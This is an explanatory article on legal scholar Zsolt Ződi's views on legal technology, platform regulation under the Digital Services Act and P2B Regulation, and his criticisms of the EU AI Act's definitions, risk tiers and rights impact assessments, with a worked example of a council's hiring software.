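# Zsolt Ződi on regulating artificial intelligence and online platforms

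## Ződi's career and his work on computers in law

Zsolt Ződi is a Hungarian legal scholar who writes about the regulation of online platforms and artificial intelligence and the use of computers in legal work. He is a research professor at Ludovika University of Public Service in Budapest. In his later writing, he often discusses two European Union laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the general law on online intermediaries and platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks. The AI Act is the general law on AI systems and sets duties according to the risk a system poses. Most of Ződi's work is legal theory, and much of it is in Hungarian.

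Ződi came to these subjects through legal publishing. According to his profile page at Ludovika University of Public Service, he took his law degree at the University of Miskolc in 1991 and taught legal theory there for five years. He then worked for two publishers of legal information, Wolters Kluwer Hungary (1996–2010) and Opten Informatics (2010–2013), where he was publishing director. In 2012 the University of Pécs awarded him a doctorate in legal informatics, the study of computers in legal work. He later held posts at a social science research centre, the University of Miskolc and Corvinus University of Budapest, and joined Ludovika in 2019.

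Ződi kept the publisher's habit of asking what a tool costs. In *Bevezetés* ("Introduction"), the opening chapter of a Hungarian volume on legal technology from the early 2020s, he argues that courts and other large state bodies have to adopt such tools first, because most Hungarian law firms are too small to earn back the price. He calculates that if a program that assembles standard documents saved each of 2,000 judges ten minutes a day, the courts would gain working time worth 352 million forints a year, or 42 posts. The ten minutes are his assumption, and he concedes that judges on fixed salaries would not turn the saved time into money.

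### Two ways to computerise law

Ződi distinguishes two methods that people often lump together. One is rule-based automation, in which software applies if-then rules written by people. For example, if a driver's measured speed exceeds the limit by a certain amount, the driver owes a certain fine. The idea is much older than the computer; Leibniz was already writing about legal axioms in 1665. Ződi calls it the "Langdell–Leibniz model", a name he borrows from the legal scholars Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou. In this model, lawyers turn all of the law into rules resembling mathematical axioms, and a machine derives the decision from the rules and the facts.

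Nobody has built the complete machine. American lawyers began using computers in the 1950s to find texts, at first with indexes and later with full-text search. Attempts to capture legal reasoning came with expert systems, programs that advise on a narrow field by following predefined decision trees. Kevin Ashley's HYPO, one of the best known, dealt with trade secrets. Its user entered the facts of a dispute as parameters, and HYPO returned past cases that either side could use as arguments. It did not determine who should win. To build such a system, specialists had to reduce statutes and judgments to linked parameters. These systems covered small areas of law, were rarely used outside the laboratory and never became widespread.

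The same if-then logic did spread in places where few people thought of it as legal technology. Payroll programs have to contain the rules on types of employment, social insurance and tax deductions, and accounting and tax software came to include legal rules too. From the 1990s some authorities went further and automated entire decisions, for instance on registrations and traffic fines, but only where the legislator had left no room for discretion or interpretation. These systems fared better than HYPO mostly because they applied rules that left little to argue about, whereas HYPO dealt with a field full of argument. Ződi therefore thinks the logical method still works in limited areas, and he expects those areas to grow as banking, shopping and contracting move online, where every step leaves a record.

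Even simple rules lose some meaning when translated into code. Ződi cites an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues as evidence that programmers can code a seemingly unambiguous traffic rule in several ways. Someone then has to make a legal decision about which version to use.

The second method is statistical. The program finds patterns in a large body of text, such as which words tend to occur together, and bases its output on them instead of on rules someone has written out. Large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work this way, as do older programs that sort contracts or predict court judgments. Ződi has used simpler versions of the method himself.

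### Judgments as data

In his main empirical study, *A korábbi esetekre történő hivatkozások mintázatai a magyar bíróságok ítéleteiben* ("Patterns of reference to earlier cases in the judgments of Hungarian courts"), Ződi (2014) asked whether Hungary was drifting towards a system of precedent like that of England or the United States. Hungarian judges cite earlier judgments even though, as in most of continental Europe, statutes bind the courts and earlier judgments, with rare exceptions, do not.

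Ződi used a computer to search the courts' online collection of anonymised judgments for references to 36,709 documents. Most of these were decisions that an editor had shortened and given a headnote, a brief summary of the legal point. The rest included guidance from the supreme court and rulings of the Constitutional Court. The search could find citations but could not show how judges used them, so he also examined the wording of 520 judgments.

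Of those 520, 157 cited an earlier decision, making 297 citations in total. The judge agreed with the cited decision in 283 of these and distinguished it (explained why it did not fit the case at hand) or disagreed with it in only 14. Judges typically quoted the headnote as if it were a section of a statute and seldom looked at the facts behind it. When a party relied on an inconvenient decision, the court might reply only that the facts differed. Citations of almost every type were rising from year to year, yet Ződi concluded that Hungarian practice was far from precedent law. A common-law judge has to work out which rule decided the earlier case and give reasons for departing from it. Ződi argues that Hungarian lawyers have learned to think in short statutory provisions and that they read judgments the same way.

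Ződi, a former publisher, found that a journal of appeal court decisions had attracted only 11 citations, although its database held more than 1,600 judgments. A rival journal that selected from the same pool was among the popular ones. He thinks judges cited the rival more partly because of reputation and partly because it was easier to find, as it was in the legal database most lawyers used.

The study describes the upper courts far better than the everyday work of the lower ones because of its sample. In 2012 the courts dealt with 492,613 litigated cases and placed 1.8% of them in the online collection, including 44% of the supreme court's cases but only 0.1% of those from local courts. Ződi also suspects that judges ignore without comment many of the precedents that lawyers cite to them, but this cannot be confirmed from the collection, which does not include the lawyers' submissions.

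Three years later, in *Law and Legal Science in the Age of Big Data* (2017), Ződi asked how such methods would affect legal scholarship. Most of it is "doctrinal", meaning that scholars read statutes and important judgments, interpret them and put them in order. His example is the question of how medical malpractice litigation has changed over five years. A doctrinal scholar would read the leading judgments. An empirical researcher might send questionnaires to lawyers and judges, or collect data on the length of trials and the damages hospitals paid, preferably from a representative sample. A big-data project would process all the hospital and court files. There the data exist before the research question does, so a researcher whose results fit no existing explanation has to find a new one.

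Ződi expects data-based research to complement and control doctrinal legal scholarship without replacing it, though some writers saw it as a way out for a doctrinal scholarship in crisis. A program that counts malpractice cases needs a definition of malpractice, which comes from legal doctrine and is often disputed. Deciding how to code a text also involves interpretation. The data, in turn, reveal regularities that doctrinal scholars must explain. His citation study supports this view, because its 14 critical citations mean little without a theory of what precedent is. He is less consistent about prediction. He rates the reliability of big-data predictions as "very high" in one place but admits in another that there is "still too little evidence about this predictive power".

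### Legal analytics and the French ban

Companies were already selling such predictions. *A big data alapú jogi elemzőprogramok* ("Legal analytics programs based on big data") describes how the products work, and Ződi also covers the subject in English in *Big-Data-Based Legal Analytics Programs*. The software downloads court documents in bulk, picks out names, dates, sums and citations, and stores them in a database. A lawyer can then search the cases, request a forecast or ask for totals, such as how often a court finds for tenants. One of the first such products, Lex Machina, grew out of a Stanford University project on patent litigation that began in 2006. The legal publisher LexisNexis bought it in 2015.

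Two experiments show what the forecasts are based on. Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues took judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on torture, fair trial and private life, removed the outcome and trained a program on the frequency of words and phrases in the rest. It identified the outcome in about 80% of cases. But the program analysed finished judgments, written by judges who knew the result, which is easier than forecasting a pending case. Theodore Ruger and colleagues attempted the harder task, predicting the US Supreme Court's decisions of 2002 from six simple variables, such as the subject of the case and the type of petitioner. Their model was right in 75% of cases and a panel of legal experts in 59%, although the model did not use the facts or the legal arguments.

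The same software can profile a single judge, showing which parties the judge tends to favour, which sources the judge cites and how often a higher court overturns the judge's decisions. In 2016 the French lawyer and programmer Michaël Benesty published an analysis of asylum cases that showed large, unexplained differences between judges. The courts rejected the accusation and attacked his method. A law passed by the French parliament in 2019 required almost all judgments to be published online in anonymised form, and made it a crime to use the data to evaluate, analyse or compare named judges and court staff.

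Critics abroad saw this as an attack on open justice. Florence G'Sell, a law professor at the University of Lorraine, replied that they had misread French law. French judges rule in the name of the Republic, often in panels that do not reveal who voted how, so a profile of an individual judge would mislead. Analysts could still compare courts and forecast cases. Caryn Devins and colleagues raise other objections, which apply in any country. They argue that no data set is free of theory and values, that a percentage gives no information about the case at hand, and that relying on past data can entrench discrimination and stop the law from developing.

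Ződi accepts much of this as an argument against machines that decide cases, but he thinks the opponents confuse deciding with advising. A judge must not rule by statistics, but that is no reason to stop a lawyer from looking at a judge's record, and judges might learn something about their own habits from it. He also considers the ban futile, since anyone hoping to gain an advantage will build the profiles in private. He offers no evidence that this has happened. He admits that his case for the usefulness of the tools is also weaker in Europe than in America, because continental courts publish far less and strict jurisdiction rules usually prevent parties from choosing a court based on its record.

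### Ex ante and ex post rules

The distinction between advising and deciding does not settle which legal work machines could take over entirely. Richard Susskind, the British author of popular books on the future of the professions, asked whether lawyers would disappear as candle-makers did once people had electric light. Ződi answers that the comparison fails because law, unlike candles, serves more than one purpose. He sorts law's purposes into two groups.

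Ex ante rules set out in advance how to act or build something so that harm is avoided. Ex post rules, such as criminal law and liability, are for judging an act after it has happened, and Ződi also calls them "lawyers' law". Both apply to road traffic. The highway code sets speed limits and rules for giving way, and the law of liability determines who must pay for the damage after a collision. Ex ante rules are meant to coordinate behaviour and control risk, while ex post rules are meant to achieve justice and have to fit the individual case. The distinction does not match the usual branches of law. Court procedure, for example, is used to judge past acts, but Ződi counts it as ex ante because it fixes the steps beforehand.

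Ződi argues that ex ante and ex post rules differ in method. They can both aim at prevention, since the threat of prison or damages also deters. An ex ante rule prescribes the steps to take, and often requires the person or company to keep adjusting to the rules, document this and report to an authority. An ex post rule attaches consequences to a wrong and leaves the assessment to a court.

That method also makes ex ante rules easier to computerise. They mostly concern the physical world and often take the form of quantities or checklists, which a machine can verify. EU rules already require certain drones to load airspace limits and obey them automatically. This is an early case of the rules built into code that Ződi discusses in his work on platforms. A judge in a criminal trial, by contrast, has to make a credible story out of conflicting testimony and then apply morally loaded concepts.

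People who expect full automation have three answers to this, and Ződi disputes each. The first is that self-executing "smart" contracts could prevent disputes from arising. Ződi replies that nobody can foresee everything a contract would have to cover. The second is that machines could learn from thousands of earlier judgments. He replies that law sometimes develops because a court departs from earlier judgments, and that this would stop if machines decided cases by averaging them. The third is that, as life moves online, complete records could leave no facts to argue over. He replies that false news spreads fastest online. This last reply is the weakest. False news shows that people can disagree about public events even when they have plenty of data, but it does not make a payment record ambiguous.

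He partly concedes the point in his own forecast. He expects technical compliance to be almost wholly automatic within a decade, and AI or simpler automata to handle the first round of small, typical disputes from online transactions. Lawyers would keep large lawsuits, company takeovers and serious criminal cases for a long time, with machines helping to search documents or suggest a sentence. When he wrote this, he saw no sign of a machine that could reconstruct and narrate the facts of a crime. Chatbots have since made fluent narration easy, and his later argument for keeping them away from such decisions relies less on what machines cannot do.

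## How to regulate online platforms

Ződi expects machines to settle small online disputes first, and these often arise on platforms, the online services that connect users and organize their dealings through data and algorithms. His 2018 Hungarian book, *Platformok, robotok és a jog* ("Platforms, Robots and the Law"), discusses platforms at length and divides them into two kinds. Horizontal platforms, such as Facebook and Google, serve a wide public for many purposes. Vertical platforms, such as Uber and Airbnb, usually run a marketplace for one kind of service. Dorina Gyetván, who reviewed the book in 2021, considers this division its most original part.

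According to Balázs Bartóki-Gönczy's 2018 review, the book's main claim is that lawyers always respond to a new technology with a metaphor, projecting a familiar legal concept onto it. They treated social networks as "intermediaries", which only pass on what others write, or compared them with "media", where editors choose what to print. Neither concept fits a service whose algorithms choose what each user sees from material that no editor has commissioned.

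Ződi sorts the legal problems of the internet by how well old legal concepts fit them. Clear rules already cover some problems, such as copyright infringement, even if people find the rules unfair or hard to enforce. In other cases an old concept seems to fit until lawyers look closely, as when courts had to decide whether a website is liable for its readers' insulting comments. For a third group, which includes most questions about robots, there was no usable metaphor. Bartóki-Gönczy thinks this is a very good way to organize the field. Gyetván is less enthusiastic about the pages on EU platform policy, which she finds descriptive.

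### Platforms as a coordination mechanism

Five years later Ződi offered a theory to replace the failed metaphors. He set it out in *Platformjog. Elméletek és hatályos szabályok* ("Platform Law: Theories and Rules in Force", 2023) and in English in *A Legal Theory of Platform Law* (2024). It starts from the work of the Hungarian economist János Kornai, who used the term "coordination mechanism" for an order that allocates resources and channels human activity. His three main mechanisms were the market, bureaucracy and ethical coordination. In a market, prices carry information and people act for profit. A bureaucracy runs on explicit rules and orders. In ethical coordination, people act out of love, respect or the wish to belong.

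Ződi adds the platform, which can replace any of these by imitating it. A marketplace platform brings supply and demand together, as a market does, but its operator watches the buyers, influences what they want and decides the order in which they see the goods. A social network offers substitutes for affection and attention, and sells advertisers the time people spend on them. A platform can displace bureaucracy altogether, because algorithms can keep applying complicated rules to any amount of data.

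Ződi argues for regulating platforms by analogy with markets and bureaucracies. Left alone, markets drift towards monopoly and crisis, while bureaucracies expand and act arbitrarily. Legislators responded with competition and consumer law for markets, and constitutional and administrative law for bureaucracies. Platforms, in Ződi's view, build up power over users who cannot easily do without them, and until recently no comparable body of law restrained that power. The analogy explains platforms' power better than their instability. Ződi writes that platforms tend to become unstable or harmful without intervention, but his examples of surveillance, manipulation and exclusion are all harms. He gives no example of a platform collapsing as a market does in a crash.

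The theory is most useful for deciding which parts of the old order deserve protection. Used-car buyers once had to visit the nearest dealer or buy a paper full of advertisements. A platform shows them every car on offer, and Ződi sees no reason to preserve their former ignorance. The new problem is the ranking, which has to be fair and sometimes understandable. But the law may need to keep information about buyers scarce, because a dealer who knew a buyer's earlier searches and payments would have an advantage that no ordinary market gives.

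Péter Mezei, one of the examiners when Ződi submitted the book for a higher doctorate, objected that this picture of control hides that platforms are ordinary companies out to make a profit. In *Válasz a bírálatokra* ("Reply to the Reviews"), Ződi (2025) largely agreed. He does not believe that platforms follow a consistent political programme, and he accepts that much everyday use involves no manipulation, but he maintains that platforms' profits depend on observing and steering users.

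### Why older law fell short

When the EU adopted its Electronic Commerce Directive in 2000, a typical interactive service was a web host, a chat room or a newspaper's comment section. The directive freed hosts from liability for illegal content they did not know about, and it barred states from requiring them to monitor everything. Platforms later came under the same rules. Ződi argues that they did not belong there because they arrange content as well as store it, they build profiles of their users, and the largest have changed the structure of public debate. Courts and national legislators began to make exceptions, for instance by requiring platforms to block content that a court had already found illegal.

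Data protection and competition law also had difficulties with platforms. Data protection law relies on informed consent, which means little when platforms collect data constantly. It also limits data to what a stated purpose requires, but for a platform the collection is itself the purpose. Competition authorities were used to defining markets by price and struggled with services that are free to users. Ződi says this is why the large platforms could buy hundreds of companies over fifteen years, mostly without the authorities having any say.

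He sees a deeper cause behind these failures. Elections, independent courts and collective labour law restrain people and institutions, and media law is directed at editors and owners, but a platform's algorithm can cut off a driver's income or bury a shop's listings without anyone deciding to harm them. Ződi acknowledges the debate over whether the technology or the people behind it hold this power. He answers that they form one system, because the decisions of a work platform's algorithm depend on the operator's settings and also on how clients and workers behave. This answer undercuts his claim that the older legal instruments are unsuited to algorithmic power. If operators choose the settings, legislators can impose duties on the operators, as most platform law does.

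Platform work is his most detailed example. Many labour lawyers regard it as essentially casual labour in digital form. Matthew Finkin compares it to industrial homework, in which manufacturers gave out work for people to do at home, saved on buildings and machines, and ordered only as much as they could sell. In *Algoritmikus menedzsment a platformmunka világában* ("Algorithmic Management in the World of Platform Work", 2022), Ződi argues in reply that platform work combines three features found together nowhere else. The platform stands between the worker and a rapidly changing set of customers. Algorithms organise the work. Because a platform becomes more useful as more people join it, a few large ones soon dominate, leaving workers with little choice.

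He concludes that employee status can be only part of the solution and that workers also need protection from automated decisions. The draft law he welcomed as a first step has since become Directive (EU) 2024/2831, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive combines both approaches. It presumes that workers are employees when the facts point to control by the platform, and it requires that a human make any decision to close a worker's account.

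### Four features of platform law

Ződi identifies four features of the new platform law and considers only the last unique to platforms. The first is a preference for ex ante rules, which prescribe conduct in advance. Under the 2000 directive, a host that learned of illegal content had to remove it promptly or risk liability, a system called "notice and takedown". The DSA keeps that liability rule but adds "notice and action", which requires hosts to set up a reporting system before anyone complains. Ződi observes that the DSA became more detailed during the legislative process, with one article almost doubling in length. He accepts that the burdens of ex ante rules can eventually outweigh their benefits, but he calls this argument "not very telling" and proposes no test for when this happens.

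The second feature is self-regulation. The DSA prescribes many procedures but largely lets platforms decide which speech to prohibit and how to design their reporting tools. Ződi doubts that this can work as it does in banking. Bankers had professional standards of prudence before legislators turned them into law, so legislators could leave the details to the profession. Running a platform is not a profession of this kind, because the platform is what Ződi calls an "empty" mechanism. It may organise taxi rides or family news, and its engineers have no inherited standards for either. The comparison is too generous to banks, whose standards did not prevent the 2008 crisis, but his point about platforms does not depend on it.

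The third approach is regulation through technology. A contract can forbid a customer to copy a film, but the prohibition is unnecessary if the file cannot be copied. Similarly, the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer recommendations that are not based on profiling the user.

Ződi sees the fourth feature, user protection, as the purpose of the whole field. It protects users from the platform's power and from other users. He borrows from consumer law but notes that it mainly lists terms a contract must not contain, whereas platform law lists what the contract must contain. He distinguishes five tools for protecting users. His article sometimes follows the numbering of the draft DSA; the table gives the final numbers.

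| Tool | Main duties of the platform | DSA articles |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against illegal content | Offer easy reporting, give priority to reports from approved expert bodies ("trusted flaggers"), act against misuse | 16, 22, 23 |
| Required contract terms | State the restrictions on use and how it moderates content | 14 |
| Protection of accounts and speech | Give reasons for removing content or closing an account | 17 |
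| Transparent algorithms | Explain the main criteria behind recommendations | 27 |
| Complaints | Run an internal complaint system and engage with outside dispute bodies | 20, 21 |

Kinga Kálmán, who reviewed *Platformjog* in 2023, points out that Ződi's "users" can be businesses as well as private people. This makes user protection a less decisive justification than he suggests. Buyers and sellers are both users, as are the person who writes a post and the person who reports it, and a regulator cannot tell from the principle whose interest should prevail. Kálmán praises Ződi for deriving the law from a theory of platforms instead of extending old doctrines, but she would have liked him to assess the DSA in light of that theory.

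### Rules built into code

Ződi is most doubtful about regulation through technology, and he identifies four problems with it. Ordinary people can read a clearly written statute, but they may not be able to understand a rule inside a program. If they see only the program's output, they may not learn the reasons for it. It is unclear who makes such rules and whether the political community has a say. And people cannot break these rules, although breaking a rule is sometimes right, as when a driver speeds to get an injured passenger to hospital.

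Some theorists go further and expect code to replace law. William Lucy, for example, has written of the "death of law". Ződi and Bódig (2025) disagree in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, and they base their reply on an example from the theorist Roger Brownsword. A golf club used to punish players who drove their carts off the path, but then bought carts that cannot leave it. Brownsword concludes that the players are no longer following a rule, because a rule guides only those who could disobey it.

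Ződi and Bódig, a legal theorist at the University of Aberdeen, accept this for the players. But somebody chose the carts' settings, and the law can guide that person. Legal guidance has therefore moved from the many people who use the technology to the few who design, own and run it. They add that this shift suits modern state law, which has long included detailed, easily computerised compliance rules as well as the contract and liability cases that legal theorists prefer to discuss.

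This answers the claim that law is dying, but it should not reassure users much. If the law works through a few companies, those companies gain influence over it. Ződi and Bódig count 22 services, run by six companies, that were covered by the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. Regulators adjust the rules in continual dialogue with firms that know the technology better than they do, while users hardly ever deal with a public authority. The argument also depends on some person remaining responsible for the code. Lucy thinks that software acting on data may one day leave no such person, but Ződi and Bódig dismiss this possibility as "a hypothetical at best".

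### When a platform closes a seller's account

Suppose a woman sells handmade lamps through a large online marketplace in the EU. Its software flags several of them as counterfeits, and the company decides to terminate her account. The DSA protects her, and so does the older Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation of 2019, which covers businesses that reach consumers through platforms.

The seller's contract must state, in plain language, the grounds on which the company may close an account. Under Article 4 of the P2B Regulation, the company must send her its reasons at least 30 days before the termination takes effect, in a form she can keep, such as an email. The notice period does not apply if she has repeatedly broken the terms or if the law requires faster action. It also does not apply to suspensions, for which the company may give its reasons when the suspension takes effect, so she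 could still lose a month's sales without advance notice. Article 17 of the DSA also requires the company to tell her whether it used automated means and how she can challenge the decision.

A seller who loses her account can complain to the company free of charge for at least six months, and Article 20 of the DSA bars the company from deciding the complaint by software alone. If the company rejects her complaint, she can turn to a certified dispute body under Article 21, whose decision does not bind the company, or to a mediator under the P2B Regulation. She can also go to court. Despite this elaborate procedure, the company still largely decides how many doubtful listings are enough to close a seller's account, which is Ződi's point about self-regulation.

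The 30-day notice may not be permanent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the P2B Regulation, saying that later laws had largely overtaken it. The DSA has no such notice period, so the seller's protection would depend on which parts of the P2B Regulation legislators kept.

The complaint systems may also not work as intended. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had broken the DSA because users who appealed could not add explanations or supporting evidence. The finding concerned social networks, but it shows how a company can provide the complaint system the law requires and still design it so that complaining achieves little. Ződi's theory counts the existence of such tools as user protection and has no way to measure how well they work.

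### The examiners' objections

The examiners also questioned whether "platform law" exists. Barna Mezey cited Frank Easterbrook, an American judge who in 1996 mocked the idea of a separate law of cyberspace by comparing it to a "law of the horse". Easterbrook argued that one could collect thousands of cases about people kicked by horses and learn nothing from them without studying the general law of damages.

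Ződi admits that he had not read Easterbrook before. His simpler answer is that, unlike horses, platforms now have thousands of pages of legislation written specifically about them. He then repeats the American law professor Lawrence Lessig's reply to Easterbrook, which is that code is the main means of controlling behaviour in cyberspace and compels people directly. A person without the password does not get in, whereas someone who breaks a law faces force only after many steps, if at all. Lessig's reply shows that code deserves study, but it does not single out platforms, because code also controls cash machines and cars.

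His last argument, that platform law has begun to develop its own concepts and principles, is better. He agrees with Easterbrook that a field of law needs these. Legislators in media, labour and consumer law repeatedly use the same devices to regulate platforms, such as transparency duties, complaint procedures and required contract terms. He concedes that the case law is still sparse. He also says he chose the term "platform law" partly as a provocation, and could have called the book "The Regulation of Platforms" and left almost all of the text unchanged. These concessions leave a more modest claim, that lawyers understand these rules better when they read them together. The seller's case supports this claim because she needs two regulations to work out her rights.

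Csongor Herke, in *Vélemény* ("Opinion"), considered the chapter on the four features the best in the book but found too little in it about courts and enforcement after the event. Ződi did not answer this criticism in his written reply. The gap matters because a seller who has exhausted the complaint procedures needs a court, and she can learn little from the theory about what a judge would do. Herke and Kálmán both noted that China was missing, and Ződi promised to cover Chinese platforms in any new edition. The Hungarian Academy of Sciences later awarded him the doctorate (Institute of the Information Society, 2026).

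Mezey mainly criticised Ződi for taking too favourable a view of platforms and the state. Ződi had argued that platforms do not threaten states, partly because a platform cannot send a policeman to anyone's door. In his reply he concedes that this argument was insufficient and adds that platforms have no army, currency or schools of their own. He also recommends that governments adopt some of the platforms' techniques. A state system could keep a profile of each citizen, warn them before a vehicle registration expires, and issue the necessary papers after a birth or a marriage. He acknowledges that the same system could serve a tyranny and that the book did not discuss this danger. He believes legal safeguards, public scrutiny and the design of the algorithms could prevent it, but he does not say what those safeguards would be.

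## How to regulate AI systems: Ződi on the EU AI Act

The AI Act, like the Digital Services Act, consists mainly of ex ante rules. It takes its method from product safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a toy or a machine against set requirements before selling it. Ződi thinks this is the wrong model for a law that also has to protect people's rights.

Ződi made several criticisms on 18 September 2025, in a public debate with Szabolcs Szolnoki, Hungary's deputy state secretary for technology. Berkes (2025) reported the debate in *The evolving role of legal scholarship* for the Institute for Legal Studies, which co-hosted it. Ződi's other criticisms come from an article and a book chapter, which this section describes using other writers' summaries.

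For example, if a town council wants to buy software to shortlist job applicants, the Act requires the council and the seller to take several steps. Ződi has doubts about each of them.

### Deciding what counts as AI

The council first has to ask whether the software is an "AI system". Article 3(1) of the Act defines this as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, considers this definition far too broad. Ebers (2024) points out in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Act sets no minimum level of autonomy and that the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, but it includes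 systems that reason from encoded knowledge. A payroll program therefore falls outside the Act, but the Act probably covers a program such as HYPO, which compared a dispute with past cases that specialists had encoded.

Ződi discussed the definition of AI in a 2025 article in the Hungarian journal *Gazdaság és Jog* ("Economy and Law"). According to Herman (2026), in *Az EU AI Act hazai implementációja* ("The Domestic Implementation of the EU AI Act"), he finds it too general and abstract to separate an ordinary algorithm from an intelligent system. He also objects that the definition is static, whereas a system that keeps learning can change after it is classified. He proposes that lawyers identify AI by its role in supporting decisions, its ability to learn and its effect on society, rather than by technical features alone, and that they distinguish adaptive systems from rule-based ones.

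These criteria can conflict. A rule-based program that calculates welfare benefits cannot learn, but it can affect thousands of people, and Herman does not explain which criterion would then prevail. The Act also has risk classes for judging a system's effect on society as a separate step, so including that effect in the definition would combine the question of whether a system is AI with the question of how risky it is.

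By the September debate, Ződi seemed less worried. He had at first found the European Commission's "soft, philosophical" definitions impractical for IT professionals, but he now thought most organisations would manage to identify which of their systems the Act covers. The council would have little trouble, because software that ranks applicants using patterns learned from earlier hiring is AI under both Ződi's definition and the Act's.

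### Sorting systems by risk

The Act then sorts AI systems into four tiers. It bans some practices, such as manipulating people with techniques they do not notice. It allows high-risk systems only if they meet detailed requirements. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, it mostly requires that people be told they are dealing with AI. It leaves the remaining systems largely alone.

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs a safety check, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and access to public benefits. A provider (the company that develops the system) can avoid the high-risk duties by documenting that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only finds duplicate files. The council's software is high-risk because it evaluates people.

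Ződi told the audience that nearly all AI systems in the public sector are likely to be high-risk. This is plausible for systems that help to decide on benefits, school places or asylum, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes many tasks performed mainly by the state. It is less plausible for everyday office tools, since a system that translates letters or polishes press releases is not high-risk just because a public body uses it.

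He also doubted that one law could suit all the different sectors the Act covers. Ebers gives the example of medical devices. EU law on these devices lets a manufacturer justify a risk by a greater benefit, so an opaque program may be acceptable if it diagnoses more accurately than a transparent one. The AI Act applies to the same devices, and Ebers finds it unclear whether the Act permits that trade-off. Ebers adds that little evidence supports the risk categories. The Commission relied heavily on a public consultation, and the European Parliament and the member states then added categories with little or no justification.

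Ződi went further and criticised modern governments for over-regulating while trying to keep an "unfulfillable promise" to protect citizens from all harm. He seems to have become more receptive to the argument about excessive burdens, which he had called "not very telling" in his work on platforms. His criticism of over-regulation only partly fits the Act, because it leaves the lower tiers largely unregulated.

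### Product rules and human rights

The company selling the software now has to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets set requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The company must manage risks, examine its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, make human oversight possible and test the system's accuracy and security. If it chooses to follow harmonised standards, which are technical specifications drawn up by European standards bodies, the authorities will presume that it complies with the requirements those standards cover. For a hiring tool, the company does the assessment itself and then attaches the CE mark, which is also used on toys and kettles. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* describes extending this procedure from safety to fundamental rights as new and difficult.

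Ződi argues that product rules are unsuitable for preventing violations of human rights. He makes this case in a chapter on engineering and legal approaches in a Hungarian volume on responsible AI. Hungary's media authority, whose Media Council co-published the volume, summarised the chapter in a statement, which the English-language outlet Hungarian Conservative reported in *Hungarian Researchers Critique EU's AI Legislation and Warn About Societal Impacts*. According to Ződi, the idea of product conformity arose for physical goods and depends on measurable, "engineering-like" properties. An inspector can measure how hot a kettle's handle gets and compare the result with a limit, but Ződi sees no equivalent for freedom of expression or the ban on discrimination, and still less for democracy or the rule of law.

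Ebers agrees that the two fit together badly and gives further reasons. Regulators who think in terms of risk rank harms on a scale, but an act either violates a right or does not. Such regulators also look at society as a whole, so a modest gain for many people can outweigh a grave injury to one. Almada and Petit (2025) are more cautious in *The EU AI Act*, warning that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. This leaves open whether a more careful combination could succeed.

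Ződi's contrast makes product safety look more objective than it is. A thermometer measures the temperature of a kettle's handle, but somebody still has to decide how great a risk of burns is acceptable. But once regulators have set the limit, an inspector can apply it to every kettle, whereas discrimination cases often depend on the employer's reasons and the applicant's circumstances, so a court has to judge each one individually.

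### What a selection ratio shows

Suppose the council tests the software on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The software shortlists 300 people from the first group (30%) and 180 from the second (18%), so applicants from the second group succeed 60% as often as those from the first. It would have had to shortlist another 120 people from the second group to make the rates equal. With groups this large, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A rejected applicant who knew only her own result could not have discovered it.

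The ratio does not show the cause. Fewer people in the second group may hold a licence that the job requires, or the software may mark down anyone who has taken a career break. A court might accept the first reason and reject the second. The ratio also does not show whether the software wronged a particular applicant, who might have missed the shortlist anyway. Even with a ratio of 1, the software could be unfair, for example by picking the best applicants from one group and choosing at random from the other.

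The same test appears to show a much smaller difference if the council compares rejections instead. The rates are then 82% and 70%, a ratio of about 1.17.

Ződi is therefore right that a measurement cannot settle whether discrimination has occurred, but it can help people decide where to look. A standard could require the company to investigate whenever the ratio of success rates fell below, say, 0.8, and leave the verdict to lawyers. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests that the Act may push researchers towards reproducible ways of measuring AI risks and towards studying how protections for different rights interact, though the paper does not claim that this has happened yet.

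A stronger reply to Ződi comes from the Act. Member states must name the authorities that protect fundamental rights, and these authorities may demand the documentation that the Act requires. By late September 2025, 25 member states had named theirs, according to a briefing by the Hungarian parliament's research service (Képviselői Információs Szolgálat, *A mesterséges intelligencia rendelet végrehajtása*, 2025). Latvia named only its ombudsman, while Belgium named 26 bodies. An equality authority could use the council's test results in a discrimination case. Ex ante rules would then supply evidence for an ex post judgment, which Ződi's own division of the law allows. This works only if the company has run the right test and kept the results.

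### The rights impact assessment

Before it starts using the software, the council must itself assess how the system will affect fundamental rights. Article 27 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires this of public bodies and some private ones that use high-risk systems. The council has to describe how it will use the software, whom this will affect, what harm could follow, how people will supervise the system and what the council will do if something goes wrong. An ordinary private employer using the same software would not have to do this.

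Ződi predicted that the assessment would become a "ticking exercise" for auditors. He said that effects on human rights are difficult to quantify and do not suit a product-compliance approach, however noble the lawmakers' intentions. Parts of Article 27 support his prediction, because it provides for a template questionnaire and requires the council to notify the authority of the results but not to wait for approval. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a similar complaint about the whole Act. It argues that the duties that "bite hardest" are those an auditor can check, and that the Act does not force a public decision before a system goes into use, which environmental law can do.

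Yet Article 27 requires descriptions, not a score, so the difficulty of quantifying rights does not by itself make the assessment meaningless. The council could explain in words why it accepts or rejects a ratio of 0.6. The greater danger is that nobody with the power to stop the project will read the explanation. Legislators could fix that by requiring approval for the most sensitive uses, although this would add to the regulation Ződi already finds excessive. He made his prediction before any organisation had to complete such an assessment, so he had none to judge by.

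### Soft law and overlapping rules

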